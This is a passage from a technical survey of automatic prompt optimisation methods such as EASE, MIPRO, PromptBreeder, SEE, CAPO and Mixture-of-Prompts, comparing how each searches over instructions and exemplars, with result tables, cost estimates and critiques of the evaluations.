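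The embedding model is separate from the target, so text-only access to the target is enough.

The fourth step measures resemblance by optimal transport, the smallest total distance needed to move one collection of points onto another. The points are the vectors of single exemplars and validation questions, and the distance between two points is one minus their cosine similarity. EASE can compute these vectors once and reuse them, but it has to compute a new vector for each whole list. On a news task, this filter cut the time per round from 217 seconds to 15.

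The fifth step is a neural bandit, a method that balances trying what looks good against learning about what is unknown. It maximises

predicted score + ν × uncertainty

where ν sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose that list A has a predicted score of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.02, and list B has 0.66 and 0.10. With ν = 1, the totals are 0.72 and 0.76, so the search tries B. With ν = 0.01 it tries A. Wu and colleagues used 0.01, because drawing new lists in every round already provides plenty of exploration. When they kept the same 1,000 lists throughout, larger values worked better.

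To test whether order matters to the predictions, they replaced the vector of the joined text with the average of the exemplars' separate vectors, which is the same in any order. Across 24 settings (the four unfamiliar tasks at six levels of label noise), the order-aware version had higher test accuracy in 15 and the averaged version in seven, with two ties.

EASE's advantage over random search is much larger on tasks the model doesn't know well. On 24 familiar language tasks, EASE had the best or tied for best test score on nine, and random search did on eight. In the 24 unfamiliar settings, EASE was best in 21. These tasks included inferring the rule y = −4x + 6 from pairs of numbers, and classifying news with the topic labels switched around. Wu and colleagues separately trained the open model Vicuna on three of the familiar tasks. EASE's lead over random search started at 3 to 10 points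 and shrank to about zero during training. This suggests that careful selection matters less as models learn more, at least on tasks that resemble their training data.

The search can also choose the number of exemplars. When Wu and colleagues allowed up to 50 exemplars from a pool of 1,000, EASE's best prompts contained an average of 45 for the news task and 36 for a task with reversed sentiment labels. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) treats a prompt's score as an unknown function of its instruction and exemplars, and suggests finding the best prompt at each exemplar budget to learn how accuracy grows with the number of exemplars.

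### Adding an instruction to EASE

EASE treats an instruction as one more item at the front of the exemplar list. The developer first prepares a fixed set of candidate instructions, for example with APE. EASE then pairs each of the remaining exemplar lists with the candidate instructions, and the network predicts a score for each combination. EASE can consider fewer exemplar lists in each round to keep the computation constant.

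Wu and colleagues compared the two versions with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the largest test gains first. The last four tasks in the list below are the unfamiliar ones, with 10% of the labels in the exemplar pool wrong:

- **Number rule:** infer y = −4x + 6 from examples.
- **Word puzzle:** translate into a variant of pig Latin.
- **Shifted news labels:** use the label of a different topic.
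- **Reversed sentiment:** call positive reviews negative, and the reverse.

| Task | Validation, exemplars only | Validation, both | Test, exemplars only | Test, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second letter of a word | 53.3 | 100.0 | 48.3 | 100.0 |
| Shifted news labels | 51.7 | 65.0 | 30.3 | 51.3 |
| Naming a shared category | 30.0 | 56.7 | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| Word puzzle | 80.0 | 86.7 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
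| Counting objects | 73.3 | 75.0 | 52.0 | 57.3 |
| Sentiment | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.0 | 93.7 |
| English to Spanish | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 89.3 |
| Sorting words | 90.0 | 93.3 | 69.7 | 73.3 |
| Words starting with a given letter | 80.0 | 81.7 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| English to French | 88.3 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| Reversed sentiment | 48.3 | 53.3 | 31.3 | 34.0 |
| English to German | 90.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
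| Synonyms | 30.0 | 31.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Subtraction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sentence similarity | 56.7 | 58.3 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Unscrambling words | 78.3 | 80.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Picking out animals | 88.3 | 100.0 | 78.7 | 78.3 |
| Negating a sentence | 95.0 | 100.0 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| Antonyms | 90.0 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| Number rule | 73.3 | 45.0 | 42.3 | 24.0 |
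| Larger of two animals | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 59.3 |
| Rhymes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 68.0 |

Wu and colleagues report validation scores in the main text and test scores in an appendix. On validation, the joint search raised scores on 13 tasks and lowered them on three, with an average gain of 3.9 points. On test, it also raised scores on 13 tasks but lowered them on six, and the average gain was 1.8 points. The second-letter task accounts for all of the test gain, and without it the average change is −0.4 points.

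Wu and colleagues use the task of picking out animals to explain why instructions and exemplars work well together. The search found the instruction "identify and list the animals from the given words", and validation accuracy rose from 88.3% to 100%. Accuracy on the test questions barely changed.

The two largest losses came on tasks where both versions had perfect validation scores, so those scores did not predict the losses. Luck in a small sample is an unlikely explanation, because a prompt with a true accuracy of 59.3% would answer all 20 random questions correctly only about once in 35,000 attempts. The validation questions probably differed systematically from the test questions, which is also how Wu and colleagues explain gaps between the two sets of scores.

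The loss on the number rule may have occurred because the instruction wrongly described the relation between input and output and misled the model, even though the examples showed that relation. The three runs also varied widely, with a standard error of 14 points on the joint test score.

Methods before EASE could already optimise instructions and exemplars jointly, although Wu and colleagues state that they know of none. PromptBreeder, a 2023 evolutionary method from Google DeepMind, has a mode in which the exemplars change along with the instructions. Wu and colleagues cite it but describe it as keeping its exemplars constant. They also cite PhaseEvo, from February 2024, whose stated purpose was to optimise the two together. EASE's more distinctive contribution is a learned score predictor that accounts for the exemplars' order and can include the instruction.

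### MIPRO: choosing for every module at once

EASE optimises a single prompt. Optimising a program with several modules means choosing an instruction and a set of exemplars for each module, but usually only the final answer is scored. When the score rises, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPRO to deal with this problem. The method, which became part of DSPy, has three stages.

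**Bootstrap exemplar sets.** MIPRO makes several sets for each module, in the same way as DSPy's random search.

An optimiser model writes several candidate instructions for each module. The request it receives can include a summary of the dataset, a description of what the program does, and some bootstrapped exemplars. It may also include a random tip, such as "Don't be afraid to be creative!", to make the candidates more varied.

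MIPRO picks one instruction and one exemplar set for each module, runs the program on a small random batch of training questions, and records the score. It uses these scores to fit a surrogate model, a statistical predictor that needs little compute, and chooses the next combination using the model's estimates of which choices work well together. At regular intervals, MIPRO takes the combination with the best average score so far and scores it on the full training set. It returns the combination with the best full-set score.

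The surrogate is a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which divides past trials into better and worse ones and favours choices that are more common among the better ones. Because it models several choices together, it can learn that an instruction for one module works well only with certain exemplars in another.

The program for HotpotQA has two modules, and MIPRO prepared 30 instructions and 30 exemplar sets for each, which makes 30⁴ = 810,000 combinations. The budget equalled 50 evaluations on all 500 training questions. MIPRO used small batches to spread this over about 300 trials, but it still tested fewer than one combination in 2,000.

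### Instructions only, exemplars only and both

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested instructions and exemplars separately on seven tasks. The target model was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the instructions. The table compares MIPRO restricted to instructions, DSPy's random search over exemplars, and full MIPRO. Test scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

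| Task | Starting program | Instructions only | Exemplars only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic puzzles with nested negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HoVer | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| HotpotQA with formatting rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris (identifying flowers from measurements) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris with a spelling mistake in the prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
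| Heart disease (diagnosis from 13 features) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Exemplars alone beat instructions alone on six of the seven tasks. The margins were very large on Iris and heart disease, where the starting instruction named the task but gave no criteria for deciding. Bootstrapped exemplars gave the model cases to reason from, while the optimiser model failed to produce useful criteria. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also found that scores varied greatly between exemplar sets, and infer that good exemplars show the model how to reason successfully as well as how to format an answer.

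The results are less one-sided when the comparison includes other instruction searches. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues write that random search over exemplars beat the best instruction-only method on every task but one. On the ScoNe test set, however, two other instruction searches averaged 76.1% and 75.7%, compared with 75.4% for random search. On ScoNe and HoVer, a stronger model, GPT-4o, also generated the exemplars. The small model may have gained some of GPT-4o's ability from them, so the gains on these two tasks don't show that a small model's own answers make useful exemplars.

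Instructions mattered most on the version of HotpotQA with formatting rules. The program had to write people's names in lower case and places without punctuation, end dates with "Peace!" and put everything else in capitals. An instruction can state all these rules directly, whereas a few exemplars may not cover all four cases, and the model has to infer the rules from them even if they do. Optimising instructions scored 14.6%, compared with 10.4% for optimising exemplars and 23.3% for optimising both.

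The starting instruction already contained the rules, so the search did not discover them. The optimiser model only had to phrase them in a way that Llama 3 would follow. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their methods have little ability to infer such rules without a handwritten starting prompt.

The full version of MIPRO scored highest in the table on five tasks, although its lead on ordinary HotpotQA was not statistically significant. Random search over exemplars did better on the other two, Iris and heart disease. On Iris, MIPRO scored higher on the training questions (98.4% against 95.2%) but lower on the test, which suggests overfitting, though the test set has only 75 flowers. On heart disease, MIPRO scored lower on the training questions too, so its larger search apparently failed to find a combination as good as the one the simpler search found.

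The spelling mistake also affects how strongly the Iris result supports joint search. In the first version of the paper, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested Iris only with a prompt that accidentally spelled the species name "versicolor" as "versicolour", and MIPRO won by ten points. They later added a test with the correct spelling, and the exemplar-only search improved from 58.7% to 94.1%, overtaking MIPRO. Much of the original advantage thus came from repairing a faulty instruction. This is useful because developers do write faulty prompts, but a person who noticed the mistake could easily have corrected it.

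For a small model from 2024, the results support starting with exemplars and adding an instruction search when the task has rules that examples do not make clear. The results are weaker evidence about newer models. In 2025, GEPA outscored MIPROv2, MIPRO's successor, while optimising only instructions.

### The limit of prepared pools

Both EASE and MIPRO choose from pools that are fixed before the main search begins. EASE takes exemplars from a dataset and instructions from a list, while MIPRO writes its own instructions and bootstraps its exemplar sets. Each method uses scores to decide which candidates to combine, but not to write better ones. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call this a shortcoming of the surrogate approach.

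Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tested a variant, MIPRO++, that learns which settings produce good instructions. For each trial, its surrogate model chooses settings such as the tip, the temperature and whether to include the summary of the dataset, and the optimiser model uses them to write a new instruction. On the ScoNe test set, this raised the instruction-only score from 71.5% to 75.7%, but on HoVer it made no real difference. They tested the variant only for instructions, without exemplars in the target model's prompt.

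Larger pools are more likely to contain a good candidate, but they also need more trials. As a rule of thumb, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues kept the number of candidates per choice below the number of trials divided by the number of choices. With 300 trials and four choices, the limit would be 75. For EASE, a larger pool of exemplars can reduce accuracy. It scored 35.3% on the test questions with a pool of 1,000 labelled news articles, but 29.0% with a pool of 100,000. Filtering the pool of 100,000 by similarity beforehand raised the score to 37.3%, but the same filter lowered the score for a pool of 10,000 from 39.3% to 31.3%.

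Filtering changes which candidates the search considers but cannot improve them. If the best instruction in the pool omits a necessary rule, EASE and MIPRO can pair it with exemplars that happen to illustrate the rule, but they cannot add the rule to the instruction.

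## Evolving instruction and exemplars together

Unlike EASE and MIPRO, evolutionary methods keep making new candidates throughout the search. They hold a population of prompts, score them, copy and alter the better ones, and discard the worse ones. EvoPrompt evolves only instructions, but joint methods evolve exemplars too. PromptBreeder (2023) changes its exemplars largely at random. Later joint methods choose these changes more deliberately, search more efficiently, or both.

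### PromptBreeder's units

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves a population of 50 "units". Each unit usually has two task-prompts, which together serve as the instruction. The target model responds to a question under the first task-prompt, then receives its response with the second task-prompt and gives a final answer. Each unit also has a mutation-prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt", which the optimiser model follows to rewrite a task-prompt. In the few-shot version, the unit also has a list of correct workings-out, which are self-generated exemplars with a chain of thought.

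To start the search, the developer supplies a short description of the problem. PromptBreeder adds a random mutation-prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step", and the optimiser model's continuation becomes a task-prompt. The search then runs as a series of two-way contests, called binary tournaments:

1. Pick two units at random.
2. Score each on 100 questions drawn at random from the training set.
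3. Copy the unit with the higher score, alter the copy, and overwrite the other unit with it.

In each generation, every unit competes once, so 25 units survive and altered copies replace the other 25. The experiments typically ran for 20 to 30 generations and used PaLM 2-L as the underlying model.

PromptBreeder has five classes of mutation:

| Class | How it changes a unit |
|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The optimiser model writes a new task-prompt from the problem description, or rewrites an existing one as the mutation-prompt asks |
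| Estimation of distribution | The optimiser model continues a list of the population's task-prompts or of past winners |
| Hypermutation | The optimiser model writes a new mutation-prompt, which PromptBreeder uses at once to rewrite the task-prompt |
| Lamarckian mutation | The optimiser model guesses the instruction behind a correct working-out |
| Crossover and context shuffling | A task-prompt from another unit replaces the current one, or the list of exemplars changes |

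Hypermutation changes how the search rewrites prompts, and Fernando and colleagues present it as the method's main novelty. Lamarckian mutation matters more for joint search because it carries information from successful answers back into the instruction. It works much like APE, but infers the instruction from the model's own reasoning.

Some of the mutations depend on quirks of the model. In one version of the list-based mutation, PromptBreeder sorts the task-prompts from worst to best but describes the order to the model as descending, because an accurate description made the model's new entry too similar to the last one on the list.

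### How the exemplars change

Context shuffling fills the exemplar list only with worked solutions that reached the right answer. PromptBreeder puts this list before the task-prompt whenever it scores the unit. Each scoring uses new questions and so produces new correct solutions. If the list is full, one of the new solutions, chosen at random, replaces an existing exemplar.

PromptBreeder also occasionally resamples the whole list. Fernando and colleagues give the chance as 10%, "with probability inverse to the maximum context list length". If this means multiplying 10% by one over the maximum length, a list with room for five exemplars would be resampled about 2% of the time.

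One objection is that this procedure varies the exemplars without optimising them. EASE predicts which exemplar lists will score well, and MIPRO learns which exemplar sets work well with which instructions. PromptBreeder checks only that a worked solution reached the right answer, so a trivial solution is as likely to enter the list as an instructive one, and it may displace the most useful exemplar.

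Selection acts on the whole unit, so a unit whose exemplars hurt the target model's performance tends to lose its contests and disappear, while a unit with helpful exemplars tends to win and pass them on to its copy. Random variation can therefore produce good lists without any rule for choosing exemplars. The exemplars also tend to suit the instruction, because they come from runs under the unit's own task-prompts or those of its recent ancestors.

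How well this works depends on whether selection spreads a good exemplar faster than random replacement removes it. Suppose an exemplar adds two points to a unit's accuracy of about 80%. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of four points, so if this unit competes with one that lacks the exemplar and they answer different questions, it wins only about 64% of the time. A winner leaves two copies and a loser none, so the exemplar averages 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 copies per contest. If each list holds five exemplars and loses one at random, the average falls to 1.28 × 0.8 = 1.02, and the exemplar spreads by only about 2% per generation. With ten exemplars per list, it would spread by about 15%. Selection therefore optimises the exemplars, but in short lists it can preserve only those with a fairly large effect.

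### PromptBreeder's scores and cost

Fernando and colleagues ran PromptBreeder with and without exemplars on eight reasoning datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent with PaLM 2-L.

| Dataset | Without exemplars | With exemplars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (commonsense reasoning) | 71.8 | 80.2 | +8.4 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 90.2 | 93.7 | +3.5 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 96.4 | 98.9 | +2.5 |
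| AQuA-RAT (arithmetic reasoning) | 62.2 | 64.6 | +2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.4 | 85.9 | +0.5 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 99.7 | 100.0 | +0.3 |
| GSM8K | 83.9 | 83.5 | −0.4 |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 87.8 | 87.1 | −0.7 |

Exemplars raised accuracy on six datasets and lowered it on two, with an average gain of 2.1 points. Half of the total gain came from StrategyQA, and the average gain over the other seven was 1.2 points. The two losses are too small to mean much, because even on 1,000 test questions a score of 84% has a standard error of 1.2 points.

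These gains do not show that evolution found good exemplars, since any correctly worked examples might have helped as much. A fair control would add such examples, chosen at random, to the best evolved instruction, which is a simple form of staged search.

PromptBreeder also outscored the other few-shot methods in its paper on every dataset except AddSub, but that comparison mixes two models. On GSM8K, PromptBreeder scored 83.5% with PaLM 2-L, while human-written reasoning demonstrations scored 58.4% with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The zero-shot comparison is fairer because PromptBreeder (83.9%), OPRO (80.2%) and APE (77.9%) all used PaLM 2-L. PromptBreeder's best zero-shot prompt for GSM8K was the word "SOLUTION", and its success is no easier to explain than that of OPRO's prompt telling the model to take a deep breath.

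PromptBreeder's search requires many calls to the target model, almost all of them for scoring. If it scores each of 50 units once per generation on 100 questions, using two task-prompts in sequence for each question, it makes 10,000 calls per generation, or 200,000 to 300,000 over 20 to 30 generations. Rewriting the prompts adds only a few dozen calls per generation.

### SEE: alternating broad and local search

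Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PhaseEvo*, blame the slowness of such searches on the random choice of mutations. They ran each of their own mutation types 100 times from four different starting points to measure how often it helped and how quickly. Rewriting a prompt in response to its errors brought fast gains that soon ran out. Combining several prompts was slower but could rescue a search that had stalled. Their method therefore uses each type at a different stage:

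1. **Broad start.** The optimiser model infers prompts from labelled questions and answers, or paraphrases prompts that people wrote.
2. **Local correction.** One model call examines a prompt's errors and suggests improvements, and another rewrites the prompt.
3. **Broad recombination.** The optimiser model merges two prompts, or writes a new one from a list of several.
4. **Local polishing.** The optimiser model paraphrases the best prompts.

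The search moves to the next stage when the current one stops producing gains, but it waits longer before leaving the recombination stage. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later published the method as *SEE*.

SEE chooses which prompts to merge by comparing the questions they get right. Suppose prompt A answers the first three of five validation questions correctly, B the first two, and C the last three. A and B differ on one question, while A and C differ on four. Merging A with C is more promising because each answers two questions that the other gets wrong.

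Unlike PromptBreeder, SEE treats the whole prompt as one text. The optimiser model can add an exemplar, remove one or invent a new one while it rewrites the instruction. The model's exemplars can be wrong, so Cui and colleagues checked 92 that the search had produced and found 90 correct. The other two had wrong sentiment labels, and correcting them did not change the prompt's score. About a quarter of the exemplars matched questions in the training set.

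A SEE search takes about 12 iterations and 4,000 API calls, an estimated 50 to 75 times fewer calls than PromptBreeder. SEE's prompts beat PromptBreeder's few-shot prompts on 18 of 24 short language tasks.

Cui and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks with GPT-3.5 and report an average improvement of 46% over AELP, an earlier method for long prompts. This figure is an average of relative gains, and it is raised by a 245% gain on one task, closing brackets correctly. The average score rose from 54.9% to 66.5%.

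The 66.5% figure also uses the better of two versions of SEE for each task. The version that started from a human-written prompt averaged 65.1%, while the version that started only from labelled questions averaged 55.2%, below OPRO (58.1%) and EvoPrompt (58.0%). Much of SEE's advantage on these tasks therefore depended on a good starting prompt.

The order of the stages seems to matter less. Cui and colleagues compared their order with a random one, using the same starting population and six iterations. The best prompt from their order scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on two tasks and the same on the other two.

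### PromptWizard: criticism and synthetic exemplars

Microsoft's *PromptWizard* relies more heavily on the optimiser model's judgement. The model critiques the current prompt, and the method uses the critique to rewrite both the instruction and the exemplars. It also writes synthetic exemplars suited to the task and generates a detailed chain of thought for each selected exemplar.

This approach needs very few calls. *PromptWizard* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports 147 for GSM8K, compared with 915 for DSPy, 2,115 for PromptAgent and 8,490 for ProTeGi. Evaluating three prompts on 50 questions each would take 150 calls, so PromptWizard cannot test many prompts thoroughly and has to rely on the criticism or very small samples.

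PromptWizard, ProTeGi and OPRO all use a model to identify problems or write a better prompt. Zehle and colleagues see a weakness in this, because it assumes that the model can recognise what makes a prompt good. Scores often follow no pattern that a model or a person could predict, as OPRO's own experiments with similar instructions showed.

Forge, by contrast, keeps its synthetic examples out of the target model's prompt. Yuan and Qian report that the validation score rose from 60.2% to 92.5% in one run on AppWorld, where an agent performs everyday tasks through apps. The search changed only the agent's system prompt.

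### CAPO's algorithm

CAPO, which Zehle and colleagues introduced in 2025, returns to evolution but spends its evaluations more carefully than PromptBreeder. It also changes exemplars in small, controlled steps. The search needs a set of starting instructions, a short task description, a pool of labelled questions for exemplars and a separate validation set. It works as follows:

1. **Create the first population.** Give each starting instruction a random number of exemplars, from zero up to a maximum. For each exemplar, ask the target model to answer the question under that instruction. If the answer is right, keep the model's full response, including any reasoning. Otherwise, use the question with its correct label.
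2. **Choose parents.** Pick two prompts at random, without regard to their scores.
3. **Cross them.** Ask the optimiser model to merge the two instructions. Draw the child's exemplars from those of both parents, and set their number to the average of the parents' numbers.
4. **Mutate the child.** Ask the optimiser model to rewrite the instruction. Then add one exemplar, remove one or leave the list alone, with equal probability, and shuffle the order.
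5. **Race.** Test parents and children on successive blocks of validation questions, and drop weak prompts along the way.
6. **Repeat** from step 2 until the budget of input tokens runs out. Return the surviving prompts, from which the developer can take the one with the best validation score.

For example, if one parent has four exemplars and the other has two, the child gets three of those six. Mutation may then raise the number to four or reduce it to two. The child's exemplars are therefore mostly ones its parents had tested, but the search can still move towards longer or shorter lists. In PromptBreeder, by contrast, a replacement never changes the length of a full list.

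In steps 3 and 4, the optimiser model's instructions include the task description and request a merged or altered prompt, but not a "better" one. The race determines which prompts are good.

CAPO selects prompts by **racing**, an old technique from automated machine learning. It first tests all the prompts on the same block of questions, which should contain at least 30. It then compares their results question by question with a paired t-test, which tests whether an average difference is larger than chance would explain. CAPO removes a prompt when the number of significantly better prompts exceeds the number of places in the next population. It tests the remaining prompts on further blocks until few enough are left or it reaches a limit on the number of blocks. If too many remain at the limit, it keeps those with the best averages.

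Zehle and colleagues set the significance level at 0.2, rather than the usual 0.05, to eliminate weak prompts early. A single test at this level is often wrong, but a good prompt is eliminated only if it loses many tests at once, so the best prompt is very unlikely to be lost.

The last component is a **length penalty**. Without it, a search that can add exemplars has no reason to leave out one that helps only slightly. CAPO maximises

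accuracy − γ × relative length

where relative length is the prompt's number of tokens divided by that of the longest starting prompt, and γ sets the price of length. With γ = 0.05, a prompt with 80% accuracy and a relative length of 1 scores 0.75. A prompt with 78% accuracy and a relative length of 0.4 scores 0.76 and wins.

### CAPO's results

Zehle and colleagues compared CAPO with three other optimisers on five datasets and three open models. In each run, the same model was both target and optimiser. The datasets covered sentiment (SST-5), news topics (AG News), subjectivity (Subj), school mathematics (GSM8K) and everyday cause and effect (COPA). CAPO, EvoPrompt and OPRO each had a budget of five million input tokens. The table gives average test accuracy in percent over the five datasets and three runs.

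| Model | Starting instructions | OPRO | PromptWizard | EvoPrompt | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.9 | 74.1 | 39.5 | 74.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66.1 | 70.5 | 56.3 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 62.2 | 70.9 | 48.1 | 70.9 | 77.3 |

CAPO had the best score in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the best competing method by an average of 12.2 points on GSM8K and Subj, and by an average of 1.3 points on the other three datasets.

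PromptWizard did worse than the unoptimised instructions with all three models. With Llama, it scored 23.3% on AG News, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four categories. That points more to prompts that broke the required answer format than to poorly chosen exemplars. PromptWizard also used only about 25,000 input tokens per search, because it has no clear way to use more. These results cast doubt on its reliability outside its developers' own tests, but they are weak evidence about whether criticism can improve exemplars.

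In the paper's most striking example, Llama 3.3 70B solved 43.8% of the GSM8K test problems with one of the starting instructions. It solved 53.8% with EvoPrompt's best prompt and 79.2% with CAPO's best prompt, which combined a reworded instruction with two exemplars. CAPO's average across runs was 73.7%.

Llama's low starting score is surprising for a model of its size from 2024. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, solved 78.1% with unoptimised prompts in a later test by the same group. The score counted only exact matches, so Llama may have lost some points because of how it formatted its answers, not because of bad arithmetic. If so, part of the 35-point gain came from teaching the expected format, which two worked examples can do quickly, and the gain overstates how much exemplars improve reasoning.

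### What each part of CAPO contributes

Zehle and colleagues removed each part in turn to find out which ones matter, again with Llama 3.3 70B and five million input tokens. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

| Version | GSM8K | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Full CAPO | 73.7 | 88.8 |
| No exemplars | 59.2 | 89.0 |
| No length penalty | 74.9 | 89.3 |
| No racing | 75.0 | 89.2 |
| No exemplars, penalty or racing | 50.9 | 88.5 |
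| Generic starting instructions | 82.9 | 89.3 |
| EvoPrompt | 50.9 | 88.7 |
| EvoPrompt, generic starting instructions | 53.5 | 23.2 |

Removing the exemplars lowered CAPO's score by 14.5 points on GSM8K but did not lower it on AG News. Even without exemplars, CAPO beat EvoPrompt by 8.3 points on GSM8K, so its instruction search was also better in this setting. No version kept the instruction fixed while evolving the exemplars, so the experiment does not show how much evolving the instruction added to good exemplars.

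Racing saved 44% of evaluations on average and produced fairly good prompts with far fewer tokens, but it did not raise the final accuracy. The saving matters because the target model used 97% of the input tokens in these searches and the optimiser model only 3%. Developers with small token budgets gain most from racing, since it offers little benefit when a search can use the full five million tokens.

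The length penalty slightly reduced accuracy and had a mixed effect on the length of the final prompts. With the penalty, they were shorter on GSM8K (110 tokens against 128) but longer on AG News (481 against 297), where lengths varied widely between runs. Zehle and colleagues found a clearer effect during the search, as the average prompt in the population became shorter and each evaluation used fewer tokens.

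The generic instructions did not mention the task. On AG News, EvoPrompt could not recover from this start because its prompts never led the model to output a valid category. CAPO recovered because it gives the optimiser model a description of the task. On GSM8K, CAPO scored 9.2 points higher from the generic instructions than from the specific ones, a larger difference than racing or the length penalty made. Zehle and colleagues suggest that the mathematics problems already contain instructions and that a generic start leaves more room to explore. With only three runs per version, the difference may also show how much the result of an evolutionary search depends on where it begins.

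CAPO's five million input tokens would cost $10 with GPT-4.1 and $75 with Claude Opus 4, excluding output, at the prices Zehle and colleagues used to estimate EvoPrompt's cost. Exemplars made up 66% of the tokens in CAPO's finished prompts on average, so these prompts also cost more to use than EvoPrompt's.

### Later comparisons

In *DelvePO*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested PromptBreeder as a baseline for their own optimiser. With GPT-4o mini, it averaged 65.7% on four classification tasks, compared with 85.7% for EvoPrompt and 85.2% for APE. Exemplars with human-written reasoning averaged 82.7% without any search. PromptBreeder was so slow that Tao and colleagues ran it only once per task, and the other optimisers three times.

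This is weak evidence against PromptBreeder's design. It scored 45.0% on Subj, which has two categories, so random guessing would score about 50%. A working search should at least find a prompt that does as well as guessing, so the run probably had a fault in its output format or implementation. The slowness is more credible because the method requires many calls.

In December 2025, CAPO's developers ran a further comparison using *promptolution*, a software library for prompt optimisation (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025). They ran each optimiser with its default settings and gave it one million tokens of input and output combined, which cost less than $0.15 with Gemma 3 27B. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

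| Optimiser | GSM8K | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised prompts | 78.1 | 44.6 |
| OPRO | 69.7 | 56.0 |
| GEPA | 84.7 | 42.0 |
| AutoDiff (written criticism) | 88.7 | 55.7 |
| EvoPrompt | 91.0 | 53.3 |
| CAPO | 93.7 | 56.3 |

CAPO again came first, but its lead over EvoPrompt on GSM8K was only 2.7 points, compared with 22.9 in the Llama 3.3 test. Gemma started from a much higher score, which left less for exemplars to correct. The paper gives only one score for each optimiser and no measure of variation between runs, so the order of the top few is uncertain.

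GEPA's poor result contrasts with its clear win over MIPROv2. A wrong sentiment label gives GEPA much less to learn from than a failed document search does. Its default settings may also be better suited to larger budgets. The comparison shows that CAPO is a good choice for simple tasks with labelled answers and a small budget, but it doesn't test GEPA on the kind of system it was designed for, which makes several model calls.

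### From a length penalty to a choice of prompts

CAPO's length penalty requires the developer to choose γ before the search, without knowing how much accuracy a shorter prompt would lose. *Promptomatix* (2025), a tool that also generates synthetic training data, has a similar objective in which users set the balance between quality and cost. In both cases, a developer who sets the balance badly has to search again.

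Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *MO-CAPO*, avoid this choice with a search that returns several prompts. Compared with any other prompt in the set, each is either more accurate or cheaper, and the developer chooses after seeing the scores. The search tests a new prompt on successive blocks of questions and compares it with the most similar prompt in the current set. If the new prompt is no better on either measure and worse on at least one, the search stops testing it early but can still use it as a parent.

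They also count the tokens that the target model writes, which CAPO ignored. The cost of a prompt is

w_in × input tokens + w_out × output tokens

where the two weights are the model's prices. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Büssing and colleagues list $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens. Suppose that a prompt with exemplars uses 1,000 input tokens per query and leads to responses of 200 tokens, while an instruction alone uses 300 input tokens and leads to responses of 500. A million queries would cost $54,600 with the exemplars and $90,300 without them. Exemplars that show brief reasoning can thus save money even though they make the prompt longer, and a penalty on prompt length alone would push the search the wrong way.

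Büssing and colleagues tested MO-CAPO on three open models and four datasets against a standard multi-objective search that used CAPO's mutations but no early stopping. To measure the practical value of the prompts each method found, they simulated developers with different preferences, who each chose a prompt by its validation scores and then got its test scores. MO-CAPO did best in eight of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the standard search did best in three. On news topics with Mistral, the unoptimised starting instructions beat both.

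## A separate prompt for each kind of question

Every search described so far leaves the developer with one prompt to use for all the questions in a task. MO-CAPO returns several prompts, but the developer still has to pick one. Wang, An and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt is not Enough*, argue that no single instruction and set of exemplars suits a whole task. Their method, Mixture-of-Prompts (MoP), sorts a task's questions into groups and builds a prompt for each group. The name refers to "mixture of experts", an older design in which a router selects which of several specialised models handles each input. In MoP the experts are prompts, all used with the same target model.

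### How MoP builds its prompts

MoP needs a pool of labelled examples, a separate validation set and an embedding model. It works as follows:

1. **Embed.** Turn the question in each labelled example into a vector.
2. **Cluster.** Group the vectors with K-means, an algorithm that places C centres so that the total squared distance from each example to its nearest centre is as small as possible. Repeat for different values of C, and choose the value with the lowest *total squared distance + αC*. More clusters always reduce the distance, so the penalty αC is needed to limit their number. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.02.
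3. **Assign exemplars.** Put all the examples in a cluster into that cluster's prompt. If there are too many, discard some at random.
4. **Write instructions.** For each cluster, show the optimiser model examples from the *other* clusters and ask, as APE does, for an instruction that fits them.
5. **Score the pairs.** Send each validation question to its nearest cluster. Combine each candidate instruction with the cluster's exemplars, score the pair only on the questions sent to that cluster, and keep the best instruction.
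6. **Answer new questions.** Embed each new question, find the nearest centre, and use that cluster's prompt.

The fourth step is the least obvious. Wang and colleagues reason that a cluster's exemplars already show the model what it can learn from that cluster, so an instruction based on other examples is more likely to add something new.
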